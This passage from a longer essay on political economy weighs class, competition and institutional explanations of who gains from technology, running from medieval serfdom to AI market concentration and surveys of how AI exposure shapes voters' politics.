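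The historian Michael Postan attributed the western outcome to a shortage of tenants, which made lords compete for them by offering lower rents and more freedom. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarcity has the opposite effect where lords can use force, because they save more by denying workers freedom when free workers' wages are high. Each explanation fits only part of Europe, Postan's the west and Domar's the east.

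In 1976 the Marxist historian Robert Brenner offered an explanation meant to cover both halves. His *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* points out that a shortage of workers gave peasants a reason to demand freedom and lords a reason to refuse it, so the outcome depended on who was stronger. English lords tried to restrict peasants' movement and hold down wages after the plague, but by 1400 revolt and flight had defeated them. Brenner also thinks Postan's theory fails for the thirteenth century. By its logic, population growth should have strengthened the lords, yet peasants around Paris, the most crowded region in France, won their freedom in that period.

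Brenner traces the peasants' strength to their villages. In western Germany, villagers had to manage common land and coordinate their planting, and this gave them practice in acting together. Over generations they won charters that fixed rents and secured inheritance, and many villages elected their own magistrates. In the east, lords had organized the settlement of the land. Villages there were smaller and had little common land, and most had a single lord, whose agent often remained in charge. Brenner's best case is Catalonia, where peasants raised armies and in 1486 won personal freedom and secure possession of their land. (The ruling that gave them both came from King Ferdinand, which an institutional analyst would want to add.)

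The usual alternative explanation is that western Europe had stronger towns. Brenner objects that towns rarely held more than a tenth of the population, that guilds kept newcomers out, and that townspeople seldom helped peasant revolts. The last objection doesn't fully answer the argument, because a town can weaken a lord just by giving serfs somewhere to run, even if nobody there supports the peasants' cause.

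Acemoglu and Wolitzky built a model that combines Domar's argument with Postan's. When labor is scarce, the lord's goods sell for more, which makes forced labor more profitable. But a serf could also earn more elsewhere, which makes him harder to exploit. The second effect can outweigh the first if the serf has somewhere else to go.

Two later studies measured how serfdom responded to labor scarcity. Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, used a 1757 tax register to examine 11,349 villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, all of them under the same laws. Villages with more land per worker owed their lords more forced labor, though the effect was moderate, and weak towns seem to have left serfs with few alternatives. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, studied three plagues in Estonia, where deaths varied almost at random between neighboring manors. After the plague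 of 1710–12, manors demanded about 27 days of labor a week for each Haken, a unit of roughly six hectares that usually supported several households. In the simplest comparison, manors with population losses one standard deviation larger demanded about two days more. Using recorded plague deaths to isolate the effect, Raster estimated it at about five days.

These results contradict Brenner's claim that, as a rule, changes in population do not alter class relations. They don't refute his explanation of the difference between east and west, because each study covers a single territory where the lords had already prevailed over the peasants. The lords' class power also helps explain why Estonian serfs had few alternatives, since the German-speaking landlords controlled access to the towns and returned runaways to one another.

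| Explanation | Serfdom should have weakened | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Population (Postan) | wherever labor became scarce | eastern Europe |
| Population plus force (Domar) | only where lords could not use force | doesn't explain why force failed in England |
| Alternatives for serfs | near towns that let in runaways | lords could close the towns |
| Class organization (Brenner) | where villages were already well organized | charters may record earlier victories without causing later ones |
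| Law and rulers | where the crown did not help lords hold on to serfs | rulers may have followed whoever was stronger |

To tell these explanations apart, a historian would need to know, for many villages before 1348, how far they were from a town, whether they governed themselves, and which ruler they were under. If self-governing villages far from any town gained as much freedom as those near one, Brenner would be right about what mattered. If similar villages on either side of a border fared differently because one ruler returned runaways and the other did not, that would support the institutional explanation. Bohemia, where the crown forbade lords to compete for serfs, shows how such a law could work. But the law applied throughout the country, so the Bohemian data can't be used to measure its effect.

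Estonia also shows that legal change can alter less than it appears to. Its landlords abolished serfdom themselves between 1816 and 1819, but they kept most of the land, and forced labor remained legal for another three or four decades. Historians generally find that the former serfs' living standards fell at first. An institutional analyst can reply that the important institutions, land ownership and control of the courts, had not changed. But if an institution counts as important only once it has made a difference, no evidence could count against the institutional account either.

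Brenner's argument extends to technology. English lords knew of better farming methods, including one that alternated crops with pasture, but most ignored them because squeezing their serfs was an easier way to raise more money. Unlike Acemoglu's political losers, they did not fear the technology. Battle Abbey alternated crops with pasture on one manor, Marley, after it had tried and failed to turn free tenants there into serfs and bought them out instead.

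### *Power and Progress* and its critics

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson returned to the question of who chooses technology. Their main claim is that new technology does not automatically raise most people's living standards. Companies can develop machines that replace workers or machines that make workers more useful, and the choice depends on who has power, including the power to persuade. They think that technology companies have persuaded Americans to accept too much automation, and that stronger unions and different policies could change the direction of technology.

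The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review*, objects to how the book defines power. Acemoglu and Johnson write that if two people want the same loaf of bread, "power determines who will get ..." Smith replies that power then means whatever caused the outcome, and explains nothing. The same fault makes "the powerful will benefit" useless as a forecast. A defender could measure some kinds of power beforehand, for instance by union membership or spending on lobbying. Persuasion is harder to measure in advance, and Acemoglu and Johnson attribute much of persuasion's success to luck.

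Smith also finds no case in the book where a union or a government got a company to choose a different technology for the workers' benefit. Acemoglu's earlier work with Robinson offers a partial answer by showing that institutions can affect which machines companies use. In Sweden, central bargaining raised the lowest wages, which drove inefficient plants out of business and sped up modernization. In South Africa, apartheid may have delayed the mechanization of gold mining. But when apartheid weakened in the 1970s and black workers gained power, white businessmen responded by replacing labor with machines. Greater worker power therefore led to technology that was worse for employment, the opposite of what Acemoglu and Johnson hope for in *Power and Progress*.

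Smith also objects that wages grew slowly in early industrial Britain, and in America after the 1970s, because productivity did. Acemoglu and Johnson answer that some automation is itself to blame, since it replaces people without producing much more. Slow productivity growth is consistent with both explanations, so one would have to compare industries that automated heavily with similar ones that didn't.

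The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing the book for TLS (2023), disputes its claim that medieval peasants gained little because a small elite took most of the additional output. He points out that real wages in western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death and fell again more than a century later because the population grew. He is right about the west, but the history of eastern Europe suggests that peasants' gains depended on both how scarce labor was and whether lords could keep their workers from leaving.

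Seabright and Smith both doubt that anyone can tell in advance which technologies will help workers. Smith cites radiology, where experts expected AI to replace doctors within a few years, but demand for radiologists grew. This uncertainty is a serious problem for any plan to have officials approve technologies one by one. Acemoglu and Johnson also recommend changing the tax system so that it no longer favors machines over employees, which is less affected because it doesn't require forecasts about particular inventions.

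In *Economists Being Economists*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Daniel Sarewitz criticizes the book, arguing that talk of society choosing its technology is empty while owners have so much more power than workers. He writes that companies adopt worker-friendly machines when scarce labor or politically strong workers force them to. He expects America's problem of wage inequality to remain largely unsolved as long as the imbalance lasts. Yet Smith notes that American wage inequality had stopped rising by the early 2010s, while the unionized share of workers, as Sarewitz says, kept falling. A class theorist could point to the scarcity of labor in some of those years, but would need to specify in advance how much scarcity makes up for a given loss of worker organization.

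Smith would let companies develop what they like and raise workers' share of income afterward, through industry-wide bargaining and wage subsidies paid for by taxes on capital. Acemoglu's argument about the vote suggests that owners might agree to the subsidies while they still need workers and cancel them later, unless workers keep enough political power to prevent it.

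## Competition as the explanation

Workers who lack the political power to win wage subsidies may still gain from a new technology as buyers. The competition account explains how:

1. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something earns extra profit, because it can go on selling at close to the old price.
2. Other companies notice the profit and copy the method.
3. They undercut one another until the price covers only their costs and an ordinary return to investors.
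4. Most of the gain ends up with buyers, whoever owns the companies.

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter described capitalism as "creative destruction", in which new products and methods keep ruining the firms that depend on the old ones. A railway, for example, threatens a stagecoach company more than a rival stagecoach company does. If Schumpeter is right, owning the most valuable assets of one period gives owners little protection in the next.

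### How much innovators keep

Suppose people buy a million lamps a year. Every maker spends $100 on a lamp, including an ordinary return to its investors, and competition holds the price at $100. One maker then finds a way to halve its cost to $50. It charges $95 and takes the whole market, so it earns an extra $45 on each lamp while buyers save $5. Once rivals have learned the method, the price falls to $50 and buyers save the full $50 from then on. The inventor's share of the total gain depends on how long the rivals take (the table counts each year's gain as worth about 5 percent less than the year before):

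| Years until rivals arrive | Inventor's share | Buyers' share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 92% |
| 5 | 19% | 81% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| never | 90% | 10% |

Buyers receive their share of the gains as consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay. The shares would be the same if a workers' cooperative or a public fund owned the inventing firm, since competition from rivals would force it to charge the same price.

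In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the gains from innovation in the American economy outside farming and government from 1948 to 2001. He compared profits with productivity growth, because faster productivity growth should have raised profits if innovators kept most of the gain, and mostly lowered prices if they kept little. He estimated that innovators at first keep about 7 percent of what an innovation saves, and assumed that they lose about a fifth of that profit each year as rivals catch up, while buyers go on gaining. With future gains discounted at 9 percent a year, net of growth, the innovators' share is 0.07 × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.20), or about 2.2 percent.

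In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) extended the work to major industries and again concluded that producers had kept only a tiny fraction of the gains. The fallacy is that of an alchemist who learns to make gold and expects to sell all of it at today's price. Nordhaus blamed it for the 1990s bubble in technology shares. An AI lab that expected to collect the full value of American white-collar work would be making the same mistake.

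The 2.2 percent is an average over everything that raised productivity, including improvements nobody could patent, such as better warehouse layouts. A company with a successful new drug keeps far more. The figure also covers only profit above the ordinary return on capital. American owners received roughly a third of national income throughout the period, so owners as a class can do very well even when innovators keep almost nothing extra. Many of the "buyers" are also companies, which pass their savings on only if they also face competition.

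### Weaker rivals and bigger firms

Nordhaus's data end in 2001, and competition may have weakened since. The economists Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that in 1980 American firms charged on average 21 percent more than the cost of producing one more unit, and that in 2016 they charged 61 percent more. Critics reply that the higher margin has to cover increased spending on software, research and marketing, so profits may have risen by much less.

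Economists also disagree about why large firms have grown. David Autor and colleagues found that sales have moved toward very productive "superstar" firms, which pay out less of their revenue in wages. Competition can then lower labor's share of income, as customers choose the better firms. Thomas Philippon, in *The Great Reversal*, instead blames lobbying and weak enforcement of antitrust law. If Philippon is right, competition depends on rules that owners can change, and predicting how long an innovator's profits will last requires one of the rival explanations as well as competition.

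The law can also prevent copying, as patents did for years with HIV drugs in poor countries. But if rivals could copy everything at once, nobody would earn back the cost of research. In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's mathematical model of creative destruction, an innovator has a monopoly until the next innovator replaces it, and the prospect of being replaced soon makes research less attractive.

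### Gaining as a buyer, losing as a worker

Suppose a woman who makes lamps earns $50,000 a year and spends $200 of it on lamps. If a new production method halves the price of lamps, she saves $100. If she also loses her job because of that method, and her next one pays $40,000, she is $9,900 a year worse off. But if everything she buys had halved in price, her $40,000 would buy as much as $80,000 did before. The argument from cheap goods is therefore much stronger for a technology that makes most of a household's budget cheaper than for one that affects a few products. Even then, rent is a problem for the argument, because competition between software firms doesn't create more land in a crowded city.

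Marx accepted most of the competition argument but drew a different conclusion from it. He argued in the first volume of *Capital* that an owner who mechanizes first can undercut his rivals and still earn extra profit until they mechanize too. Whatever they think of machines, they must adopt them or lose their customers. A class analyst and a competition analyst would therefore both predict that firms will adopt a technology because their rivals have.

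They disagree about what happens next. Marx argued that as food and clothing get cheaper, workers can live on less money, so employers can cut wages and keep the gain. In a 12-hour day, for example, workers might need six hours to produce the value of their wages, while the other six go to the employer. Machines then halve the labor needed to make the goods workers buy. If workers only maintain their old standard of living, they work three hours for themselves and nine for the employer. If they instead keep wages worth six hours of labor, their standard of living doubles and the employer gets no more than before.

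Real wages in Britain and the United States have risen several times over since Marx died in 1883, so workers kept much of the gain. That counts against any theory in which wages stay near subsistence. It doesn't show that competition between firms was enough on its own, because workers also won the vote and formed unions in that period, and labor was often scarce. A better test would be a place where prices fell quickly while workers were plentiful and unorganized. The competition account predicts that those workers would still gain, while Marx's argument predicts that falling pay would cancel most of their gain.

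### What happened to the landowners

Europe's landed aristocracy seems to fit Schumpeter's claim about owners. Before industrialization, a small class dominated politics and owned most of the land, which was the main form of capital. Factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment, so the wealthiest people should have been in the best position to own them. Within one or two centuries, though, the aristocracy had lost its dominance in most industrial countries.

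One reason is that the valuable assets changed. Landowners knew a lot about wheat but little about cotton mills, while a manufacturer could start with one borrowed mill and reinvest the profits in more. Landowners could in principle have protected themselves by investing a little in everything, but much of the growth came from small new firms whose shares outsiders couldn't easily buy, just as most start-ups today are not in index funds.

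Landowners also couldn't tell how much a factory on their land would earn, so they couldn't set a rent that captured its surplus. They could take nearly all of a farm's surplus because a field's yield varied little and everybody knew roughly what it was. Competition among landlords also kept rents close to a single market rate, so a manufacturer who could earn ten times that rent kept the difference.

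Even if newcomers get only a small part of new wealth, the established owners' share can fall substantially over time. Suppose the old families begin with all the wealth, and each time total wealth doubles, newcomers get a fifth of the increase. Existing owners, including earlier newcomers, divide the rest in proportion to what they already have. The old families' share then shrinks by a tenth with every doubling. After ten doublings, they are about 357 times as rich as when they started but own only about 35 percent of total wealth. Ten doublings take 350 years at 2 percent growth and about 73 years at 10 percent.

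Many noble heirs are still very rich, but their power can decline even as they get richer in absolute terms, because their share can fall. The heirs people notice are also a poor sample of noble descendants. England had only 168 peers in 1707, whereas 7 or 8 percent of Spaniards were nobles in 1768, and few descendants of such a large group can be living on rents today. Many other families lost their estates to revolution or land reform, which is evidence about politics and force more than about competition.

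In the 1870s, railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Europe. Britain kept free trade, and farm rents fell. Germany introduced a grain tariff in 1879 and later raised it, which protected the estates of the Prussian nobility. The same technology therefore harmed landowners less where the law protected them, as an institutional analyst would expect.

A class theorist can accept most of this history, since Marx thought that industry had replaced one ruling class with another. The aristocracy's decline is evidence against a forecast that today's richest families will own tomorrow's economy, but not against a forecast that whoever owns the new assets will have power over people who own nothing. Today's incumbents may also do better than the landowners did, because they have bought stakes in the newcomers. Microsoft invested early in OpenAI, and Alphabet and Amazon invested in Anthropic.

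### Is AI a natural monopoly?

In a natural monopoly, one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two could. A second railway line beside the first may double the cost of the track without increasing the total number of passengers. If AI is a natural monopoly, rivals will not last and step 3 of the competition argument fails.

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has this structure, because training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. The average cost per question therefore falls as a firm gains users, and their data improve the model. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, put more weight on how fast the fixed cost is growing. They cite an estimate that spending on computing power for the most advanced systems roughly tripled each year for 15 years.

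Suppose customers pay $100 billion a year for AI (all figures are invented). Running the models costs half of that, and each firm has to spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier, so the market can support five firms. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples every year while the market only doubles, there is room for three firms after one year, two after two years and one after three. If the market also triples, all five can survive. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether the cost or the market will grow faster.

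They also describe a feedback loop that railways never had, in which a lab with the best internal model can use it to build the next one sooner and so pull further ahead. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores, as a tail risk, an extreme version in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, answer that high fixed costs matter only relative to the size of the market. Speculative estimates put the cost of training GPT-5 at around $1 billion, while OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 was more than $13 billion. They also argue that imitation is cheap. By one estimate, the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, so matching a $1 billion model would cost $125 million two years later. Extending the leader's advantage is also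 expensive, because each improvement takes a much larger increase in computing power than the last.

Goldstein and Salib argue that user data matter less than Narechania thought, because labs now improve models mainly by having them practice on problems with checkable answers. Korinek and Vipra agree that user data are not the main source of improvement. Goldstein and Salib's essay does not address the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development, which weakens their case. AI already writes most of the leading labs' code, so a lead that once lasted six months could start to grow.

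Goldstein and Salib illustrate their view with a scenario for 2045. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, in a world economy of $672 trillion, but competition holds their profit margins to about 1 percent. Their combined profit is $400 billion, or 0.06 percent of world output, and almost all the gain goes to others. Goldstein and Salib call the scenario plausible, not likely, and concede that a chipmaker or another supplier with market power could capture the gain before it reached ordinary people.

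Events in 2026 gave each side some support. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, which supports the argument that the market is large compared with the cost of training. But *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Much of the equipment will presumably serve customers, so not all of the spending is the kind of fixed cost that creates a natural monopoly. A newcomer would still need investors willing to risk sums on that scale.

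*The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) argues that access to capital has already reduced the contest to Anthropic and Google. That may be premature. Meta released a frontier model in October (Patience, 2026, *Edition 15*), and Elon Musk's xAI had earlier reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Entry is therefore possible for people who already have billions. This supports Goldstein and Salib on monopoly, but it is also consistent with class analysis.

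The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 percent of its revenue after the cost of running its models, according to *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, 许's Chinese summary of the firm's discussion. Prices are therefore far above running costs, unlike in the 2045 scenario, although the margin also has to pay for training and research. About 80 percent of third-quarter revenue came from models released since April. Anthropic's customers, at least, mostly pay for recent models, so a lab that stays ahead can earn a new temporary profit with each release.

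However, two firms may be enough for a price war. Parekh (2026) describes in *AI* how OpenAI has won business from Anthropic with deep discounts. Patience adds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leading labs can charge even if few customers switch to them.

Cheap models would not guarantee that buyers get the gain. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) advises investors to look at who owns what a model needs to be useful, such as software tools and the capacity to serve customers. In *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a model provider sells access to software developers while competing with them through its own application. Developers who have built their products around its model can't easily leave, so the provider can favor its own product without raising prices. The paper notes that software for switching between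 models is making such favoritism harder.

Even competition at every stage, from chips to applications, would not refute the class account's main claim, because owners who compete with one another can still profit when workers are plentiful, as in Roemer's corn economy. If AI makes workers easy to replace, owners of data centers and land could take a growing share of income even if no AI company earned more than an ordinary return.

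## Individual incentives as the explanation

Owners can profit from plentiful workers without acting together. Keeping a technology off the market is harder, because each owner has to give up a profit for the sake of the others. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group usually won't make such sacrifices, even when they would all be better off if everyone did. Economists call this a collective action problem. Olson thought it undermined Marx's theory, since a worker or capitalist who looks after her own interests will leave the class struggle to others.

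### Five owners and five thousand

Suppose every owner in an industry earns 100 a year with the existing machines (all figures are invented). Each new machine earns the owner who installs it an extra 10, but its added output lowers prices, which costs the owners 40 in total, spread evenly among them. If every owner installs one, each gains 10, loses 40 and ends up with 70, less than the 100 they would earn if nobody did.

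An owner who is one of 5,000 bears less than 0.01 of the damage from her own machine. One of five bears 8 of the 40. Her income therefore depends on the size of the group:

| Number of owners | Her choice | Her income if all the others hold back | Her income if all the others install |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | hold back | 100 | about 60 |
| 5,000 | install | about 110 | 70 |
| 5 | hold back | 100 | 68 |
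| 5 | install | 102 | 70 |

An owner always earns more by installing the machine, but with five owners she earns only 2 more. Five owners can also watch one another. If one installs the machine and the other four respond by doing the same a year later, she gains 2 once and loses 30 every year after that. She will keep to an agreement not to install unless next year's income is worth less than a sixteenth as much to her as this year's. If each machine did more than 50 of damage, the five wouldn't need an agreement, because each would lose more than 10 from her own machine.

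In theory, 5,000 owners could make the same threat. But one of them is always close to bankruptcy or about to retire and will install the machine anyway, so if one breach ends the agreement, it won't last a year.

Olson's solution for large groups is to reward or penalize members individually, for example with strike pay for union members or fines for strikebreakers. Much of workers' associational power depends on such arrangements.

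The individual-incentive account therefore predicts that only owners in industries with a handful of firms will hold back a technology that harms them, however weak or strong labor is. These firms also have to keep newcomers out, because a new firm with no existing profits to protect would adopt the technology at once.

### Aristocrats as individuals

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, makes a similar argument about the European aristocracy. He thinks aristocrats could have tried to stop the industrial revolution, and that doing so might have preserved their dominance for several more decades. But they were individuals, with no common commitment to keeping everyone else out of power. Many profited from industry, and some became industrialists. Barnett expects much the same with AI. People could slow it down to preserve humanity's share of control, but as individuals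 they mostly stand to benefit from it.

According to a history textbook from Macmillan, individual British aristocrats suffered little materially from industrialization, even though the aristocracy declined as a class. The Duke of Bridgewater, for example, became very rich from a canal he opened in 1761 to carry coal from his mines to Manchester. Most other landowners also had little reason to resist industrialization. Around 1850, a few thousand families still owned most of Britain's farmland, and growing cities kept up demand for the food it produced.

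However, the same families dominated Parliament for most of the century, and a law binds everyone, including those who would rather leave the sacrifice to others. Landowners used this power in 1815, when they passed the Corn Laws to keep out cheap foreign grain. So the collective action problem can't be the main reason they let factories spread. Most of them probably didn't expect to lose by it. Barnett argues both that aristocrats had no common aim and that many gained individually, and the British record supports the second claim better.

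### Why owners need less organization than workers

The German sociologists Claus Offe and Helmut Wiesenthal replied to Olson in *Two Logics of Collective Action* (1980). Olson had treated unions and business associations as the same kind of group with the same problem. Offe and Wiesenthal point out that a company is already an organization, which puts the money of many investors under one management, and that companies can compare most of their interests in money. Workers can't pool their labor this way because each remains a separate person with her own health, family and ideas about what matters in a job. A union therefore has to find out what its members want and then persuade them to take risks for it.

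Owners can also put pressure on a government without organizing. Suppose a government announces a new tax on profits, and 1,000 firms each cancel the projects that would no longer be profitable. None of them has sacrificed anything for the others, but the finance minister sees investment fall and may drop the tax. By contrast, a worker who quits on her own over a pay cut loses her wage, and the employer hires somebody else.

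This is a strong reply, but it works only when what is best for each owner also helps owners as a group. Offe and Wiesenthal can explain how owners deter a tax without a conspiracy, because each owner benefits from canceling an unprofitable project. But they can't explain how 5,000 owners would hold back a technology, because each would have to refuse a profitable machine. Business lobbying falls in between, since a favorable law also helps the firms that didn't pay for the lobbyists.

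### Does a law exist because it serves owners?

A class theorist may say that the laws favor owners even if owners never organize. In 1847, for example, Parliament limited the working day of women and young people in British textile mills to ten hours. Each mill owner profited from long hours, but together they were wearing out the workforce they all needed. Marx compared such limits to spreading guano on exhausted fields. The law may have served owners as a class, but that doesn't show that it passed because capitalism needed it.

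This is a functional explanation, which explains why something exists by pointing to its effect. Such explanations are common in social science. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* gives as famous examples Émile Durkheim's claim that the division of labor exists to promote social solidarity and Marx's claim that the state serves the interests of the ruling class.

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, who was sympathetic to much of Marx, attacked functional explanations in *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982). A law's benefits come after the law, so they can't have caused it unless something connects the two. In biology, natural selection connects them, because animals with a useful feature leave more offspring, which inherit it. Elster thought society has no general equivalent. The ten-hour law had more ordinary causes. Workers campaigned for it, with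 support from Tories who, as Marx himself reported, wanted revenge on the manufacturers for the repeal of the Corn Laws a year earlier. The benefit to industry may have been a side effect.

Elster wanted to explain people's beliefs and desires first, then their actions by those beliefs and desires, and finally the social outcome by how those actions combine. The Marxist economist Ernest Mandel quotes this scheme to attack it in *How To Make No Sense of Marx* (1989). But the scheme doesn't require people to be isolated from society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* distinguishes Weber's version of the doctrine from an older "atomism", which it illustrates with Thomas Hobbes's suggestion that we imagine men springing out of the earth fully grown, like mushrooms.

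The philosopher G. A. Cohen had defended functional explanation in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). In his view, the law is explained by the fact, already true before the vote, that such a law *would* benefit owners, and not by the later benefit itself. One can also have good evidence for such an explanation without knowing how it works. Before Darwin, naturalists were right to think that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, though nobody could describe the mechanism.

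Suppose a historian lists 40 bills and judges, before looking at the votes, that 20 would benefit owners and 20 would not. She then finds that 15 of the first group passed and only 5 of the second. Cohen could count this as evidence that benefiting owners helps a bill pass. Elster would answer that the pattern might have another cause. Perhaps simple bills pass more easily, and the bills that benefit owners happen to be simple.

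Cohen is right that a historian could discover the pattern before its mechanism. But a forecaster needs the mechanism too, because she has to know when the pattern will stop. If owners get their way by financing campaigns, a limit on donations should weaken the pattern. If they get their way because governments fear falling investment, the limit should make little difference.

In 1987 Wright and the philosophers Andrew Levine and Elliott Sober took a position between Elster and Cohen. They agreed with Elster that Marxists should work out how individuals bring about what happens to classes, but denied that statements about individuals could replace statements about classes. They compared statements about classes to statements about biological fitness. A fast antelope and a well-camouflaged moth may be equally fit, though no single physical trait explains the fitness of both. In the same way,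 owners might get a favorable law through bribery in one country and through officials' fear of losing investment in another. A description of the individuals in each country would be accurate but would miss what the two countries have in common.

Their position is convincing as philosophy, but it makes the class account easier to protect from failure. If any mechanism will do, a class theorist can always find one afterward. To meet Elster's demand, she has to name the mechanism in advance. Take the prediction that governments will get blocking votes in AI companies only where organized workers have fought for them. A usable version might specify:

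- Who acts: the unions that build data centers.
- What they want and believe: their leaders want public control over layoffs, and they think the government will give way before an election.
- Why members join in: the union pays them during a strike and expels those who keep working.
- How this produces the outcome: a stopped building site costs the developer more than giving up the votes would.

If the government got blocking votes without any union having threatened anything, that would count against the prediction. If the unions did strike but the votes came from an unrelated deal between a minister and the company, the prediction would be right by accident.

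### Robots and the radical right

The class account also usually assumes that people with the same economic interest come to support the same politics. Industrial robots provide a test of this assumption, because factory workers losing good jobs to machines seem to share an interest in stronger unions and more redistribution, which left-wing parties have traditionally offered.

In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They measured each voter's vulnerability by estimating which jobs someone of the same age, sex and education would probably have held in the same region before robots were adopted. They didn't rely on current jobs because a man who has lost his factory job to a robot and now delivers parcels would look safe.

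Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a man had a 30 percent chance of assembly work, which has an automation score of 0.8, and a 70 percent chance of shop work, which has a score of 0.2. His score would be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The researchers then combined each person's score with how fast that person's country was installing robots.

People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to the researchers' university, Bocconi. That is a large effect, since average support for these parties in the sample was about 5 percent. It remained after the researchers accounted for nativism, cultural traditionalism, globalization and fear of losing status. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent job and less satisfied with democracy.

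Exposure to automation also increased support for the radical left, but significantly less, Stanig told Dolan (2022) in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. Economic interest therefore affected politics, but it didn't unite workers behind the left. Stanig suspects that the decline of unions is part of the reason. A class theorist would welcome that explanation, since it makes politics depend on how well a class is organized. But it was a guess at the time, and he and his colleagues were still collecting the data to test it. If he is right, exposure to robots should push votes to the left in industries where unions are strong.

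### Exposure to AI

Studies of AI mostly measure a job's exposure by how many of its tasks AI can do. By that measure, psychologists and financial advisers are among the most exposed workers and roofers among the least. But a psychologist whose software writes her notes might see more patients, or she might lose patients to the software. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that models differ widely in their forecasts of which occupations are vulnerable, so exposed workers may not share an interest.

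So far, many workers exposed to AI seem to expect to gain from it. Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that western Europeans in more exposed occupations are less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. He attributes this to their hope that AI will make them more productive and better paid. *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution*, which uses several waves of a European survey, reports a similar pattern among exposed people whose work AI complements.

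The results for Britain point slightly the other way. Inglese (2025), in *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, compared graduates from different fields of study before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Greater exposure was associated with an increase of 0.02 to 0.03 points in support for redistribution on a five-point scale. The increase appeared with two of his three measures of exposure, and was only marginally significant with one of those two. He found little effect on voting. The British and western European results needn't conflict, because Inglese weighted exposure by changes in job vacancies, which makes it closer to a measure of threat.

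Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) studied AI hiring in US counties between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*. In counties where AI vacancies' share of labor demand was one standard deviation higher, the Democratic vote was 3.4 points higher. They attribute this partly to moderates who rewarded the party in power for a better local economy, and partly to educated newcomers who already leaned left. Because the Democrats held the presidency, the moderates' votes may not reflect a shift to the left, and a similar boom under a Republican president might have helped the Republicans.

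Experiments can isolate the effect of a threat better than these comparisons can. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of AI performing the most common task in their own occupation. The videos increased support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but did not change support for ordinary redistribution. The workers wanted to protect their jobs, a narrower aim than changing how income is divided between classes.

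In an earlier British experiment with 1,041 adults, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024, *Rage Against the Machine?*) found that people who had tried generative AI became more supportive of progressive social policy, even though they felt no more at risk and liked the technology more. Fear seems to have played no part in this change, so a theory in which people demand protection only when they feel threatened doesn't explain it.

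Battiston and colleagues also provide unusually direct evidence on Olson's problem. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Of those who had read no political statement beforehand, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Across the whole sample, almost 43 percent said they would sign one of three online petitions, but only about 3 percent did. Signing takes a minute or two, but one more signature hardly changes the outcome, and the policy would apply equally to people who hadn't signed. Some people probably also disliked being sent to another website. Reading a pessimistic statement about AI made people 6.7 percentage points more likely to want intervention, while optimistic and balanced statements made them about 3 points less willing to sign any petition.

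Class may also be the wrong way to divide people if members of the same class want different things from work. Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India for *What is Work For?*, with support from his employer, Google DeepMind. Only 26 percent of workers valued their job mainly for the pay. The rest cared most about purpose, company or status, and these motives were about equally common among rich and poor, and among manual and office workers.

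Workers who cared mainly about pay were the furthest left on redistribution. But people who worked for other reasons showed the strongest link between expecting AI to harm jobs in their industry and being pessimistic about politics. The same was true for believing that the political system is rigged. Jacobs's data can't show that fear of AI caused these attitudes, since gloomy people may be pessimistic about both AI and politics. If it did, a basic income that fully replaced people's wages could still leave many of them angry.

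Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and found that beliefs about AI's economic effects already divide along party lines. *The Politics of AI* reports that differences in education and occupation explain why American Democrats use AI more than Republicans do, but not why supporters of the two parties differ in how much they fear losing their jobs to AI. If people in the same occupation can disagree by party about whether AI threatens their jobs, their shared place in production can't fully explain what they believe about their own interests.

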